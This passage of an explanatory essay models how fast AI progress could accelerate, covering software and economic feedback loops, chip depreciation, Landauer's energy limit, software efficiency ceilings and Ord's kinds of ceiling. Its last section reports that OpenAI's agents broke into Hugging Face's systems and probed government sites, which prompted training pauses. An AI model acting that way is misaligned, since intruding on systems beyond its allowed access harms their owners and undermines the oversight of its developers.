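The proportional link between compute and horizons also looks weaker than it did. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though training compute had not grown any faster. Faster growth in experimental compute could explain this, but so could AI doing more of the research, which Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes doesn't happen. They acknowledge that their forecast holds only until software can accelerate without more chips. They also show that if research labour matters as well, and keeps growing, a compute slowdown would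 slow progress less.

### Revenue that pays for more chips

Better AI earns more money, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their wider model, where higher output pays for computing power and data that might otherwise run short. The strengths of separate loops add up, so a software loop that is too weak on its own could become self-sustaining with help from the economic one. For example, if each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.56% improvement through the software loop, the economic loop has to add at least 0.44%.

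AI revenue doesn't yet pay for the build-out. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026), and OpenAI's was reportedly above $40 billion in August (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Together they come to about a seventh of the $725 billion in planned capital spending. The rest of the spending depends on profits from older businesses and on investors who expect AI revenue to keep growing.

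Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so part of the money only replaces old ones. Jafari and colleagues describe this with an equation for the stock of capital. Without their term for the cost of deploying AI, and with M as the stock, it is:

dM/dt = aM^ζ − wM

Here a is the rate of reinvestment and w is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how well returns keep up as the stock grows. If ζ is below 1, the stock levels off where replacing what wears out takes all the new investment. With ζ at 0.5, a at 1 and w at 0.2, it levels off at 25 units. If ζ is above 1, growth can keep accelerating, but only if the stock starts large enough. With ζ at 1.5, a at 0.1 and w at 0.2, a stock of fewer than four units shrinks.

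Better technology can keep raising that ceiling by making each unit of capital more productive. In the model of innovation networks by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

Suppose an economy spends a fixed share of its output on research and another on machines, including chips. Let α (alpha) be the percentage increase in output from 1% more machines. Each 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly. The extra output buys more machines, which produce more output, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − α)%. Spending on research rises by the same percentage, so growth accelerates if:

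r > 1 − α

With α at one third, r has to be above 0.67 for growth to accelerate. If machines take over more of the work and α rises to 0.7, r only has to be above 0.3. With full automation, α approaches 1 because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so almost any improvement in technology makes growth accelerate. Scarce minerals or land could prevent this by keeping α below 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make a similar argument about chips. They estimate about a 75% chance that progress would accelerate if AI automated research on both software and chip technology, and about a 90% chance if AI and robots also took over chip production. These rough estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

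### Why the wider loop turns slowly

Training a new model takes months, and building a new chip factory takes years. An existing factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips add little to a large existing stock. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that producing as many chips as already existed would take about a year. They based this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which was doubling about every 12 months. That pace has continued, with the company's revenue up 106% on the year before, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

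AI will probably also take over this work later than software research, because chipmaking depends on unwritten knowledge, its experiments have to happen in the physical world, and robots have improved more slowly than software.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore find a "bumpy" scenario plausible. Software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then progress slows, and growth picks up again years later when AI both improves and produces chips. During the lull, growth would look as if it had reached the top of an S-curve.

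The delays could shrink. A population of fruit flies can double in about a day under good conditions, so physical production doesn't have to take years. The same report suggests that effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, might one day double daily, about 100 times as fast as it has recently. The fruit fly comparison is only an argument about what is possible, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that copies itself.

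### How far chips are from the physical limit

Erasing information always produces some heat. A memory cell that might have held a 0 or a 1 holds a 0 after the erasure in either case, and the disorder that disappears from the cell has to reappear in its surroundings. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy for each erased bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

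An H100 chip uses about 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. If the circuits erase between a few hundred and a few thousand bits per operation, the chip uses about 100,000 to a million times the minimum energy. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient, but not by enough to change this estimate much.

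Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill likewise estimate that chips could improve about a millionfold before they approach Landauer's limit, but only about a hundredfold with the current kind of technology. If they improve by 40% a year, a hundredfold gain would take about 14 years and a millionfold gain about 41. In theory, reversible computing could take chips beyond Landauer's limit because it avoids erasing information.

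### How much better software could get

No equation like Landauer's gives the minimum computation needed to learn a skill, so researchers use the human brain as a benchmark. A very uncertain estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train. By these estimates, better software could cut the computation needed for training 100,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as a person.

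The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI. A person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from almost nothing and learns about far more subjects than anyone could study. But the brain shows that efficient learning is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to around 5,000 kilowatt-hours over thirty years. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about 400,000 times as much in three months.

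The estimate then adds another factor of ten million for improvements beyond the brain, which brings the total possible software gain on a fixed stock of chips to about a trillionfold. This second factor has a much weaker basis. Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled a software intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In an online discussion of the method, one of them said he had asked various people to guess how large the gains beyond the brain might be, then had others review the results. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) calls itself a rough research note and warns that its authors have less confidence in its conclusions.

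The estimated room for improvement below the brain's level is also uncertain. If human-level AI took 10²⁷ operations to train instead of 10²⁹, the total room for improvement would be a hundred times smaller.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | 40 |
| Chip technology of the current kind | 10² | 7 |
| Chip technology near Landauer's limit (including the row above) | 10⁶ | 20 |
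| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ | 17 |
| Further chip production with all the Sun's energy | 10⁹ | 30 |

The gains in ability might be smaller than these numbers suggest. In the past, a thousandfold increase in effective compute produced a jump about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship holds, a trillionfold improvement in software would bring four such jumps, or twice the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

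### The lowest ceiling

Adding up the room for each kind of improvement gives the total room for growth only if nothing else limits it. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling, and growth stops at the first one it reaches.

| Kind of ceiling | Why growth would stop | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to gain knowledge and can't predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
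| Resources | The solar system has only one star | Expansion to other stars |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A new kind of chip |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may fall far short of the best possible program | A new kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Much knowledge is unwritten or doesn't exist yet | New recordings and experiments |
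| Flaws in the starting AI | The system may be unable to fix a weakness it began with | Help from people or other AI systems |

Alcohol stopped the yeast in Richards's culture before the sugar ran out, so an estimate based on the sugar would have put the ceiling much too high. The distance to Landauer's limit could likewise overstate the room left for an AI that lacks the data to learn an important skill. Ord adds that an AI could stall because its size or complexity becomes too hard to manage, long before any part of it is close to perfect.

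He expresses this as dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where f drives growth and g is a braking term that starts very small. The ceiling is the level of A at which the two are equal. Different systems could have different braking terms, so two intelligence explosions might end at very different levels.

Most of these ceilings are specific to one method, so a new method could raise them. Even the ceiling on resources could rise, though only slowly. Ord notes that settlers expanding beyond the solar system at a steady speed would reach a volume that grows, at best, with the cube of time. Every three doublings of that volume would take twice as long as the previous three, so the growth rate would fall towards zero.

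### What a higher ceiling changes

On a logistic curve, as with the bacteria in the flask, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the slowdown by only ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is a little over three years. Even so, AI would advance a thousandfold in that time by whatever measure is doubling.

In a research loop, the delay depends on whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The table uses the earlier example, in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. It compares a ceiling about a thousand times the starting level with one about a million times that level, and leaves out any slowdown just below the ceiling.

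| Return to research | Time to reach the lower ceiling | Extra time to reach the higher one |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 25 years | 150 years |
| r = 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| r = 1.2 | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| r = 3 | 3.9 years | 3 months |

When r is below 1, the ceiling hardly matters, because progress becomes very slow long before reaching it. When r is well above 1, a much higher ceiling barely changes the date on which growth stops, but AI is far more capable by then. A minimum generation time would lengthen the wait in the last row. If each generation took three months and brought one doubling, ten doublings would take 30 months instead of three.

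### Deliberate pauses

People can also stop the loop on purpose, as AI companies briefly did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A short pause delays growth without changing its rate or ceiling. If capability doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks loses about an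 eighth of a doubling. Capping the speed of growth would take a lasting rule, such as the monthly limit on capability gains that Ord mentions as one option, and the rule would have to cover competitors too.
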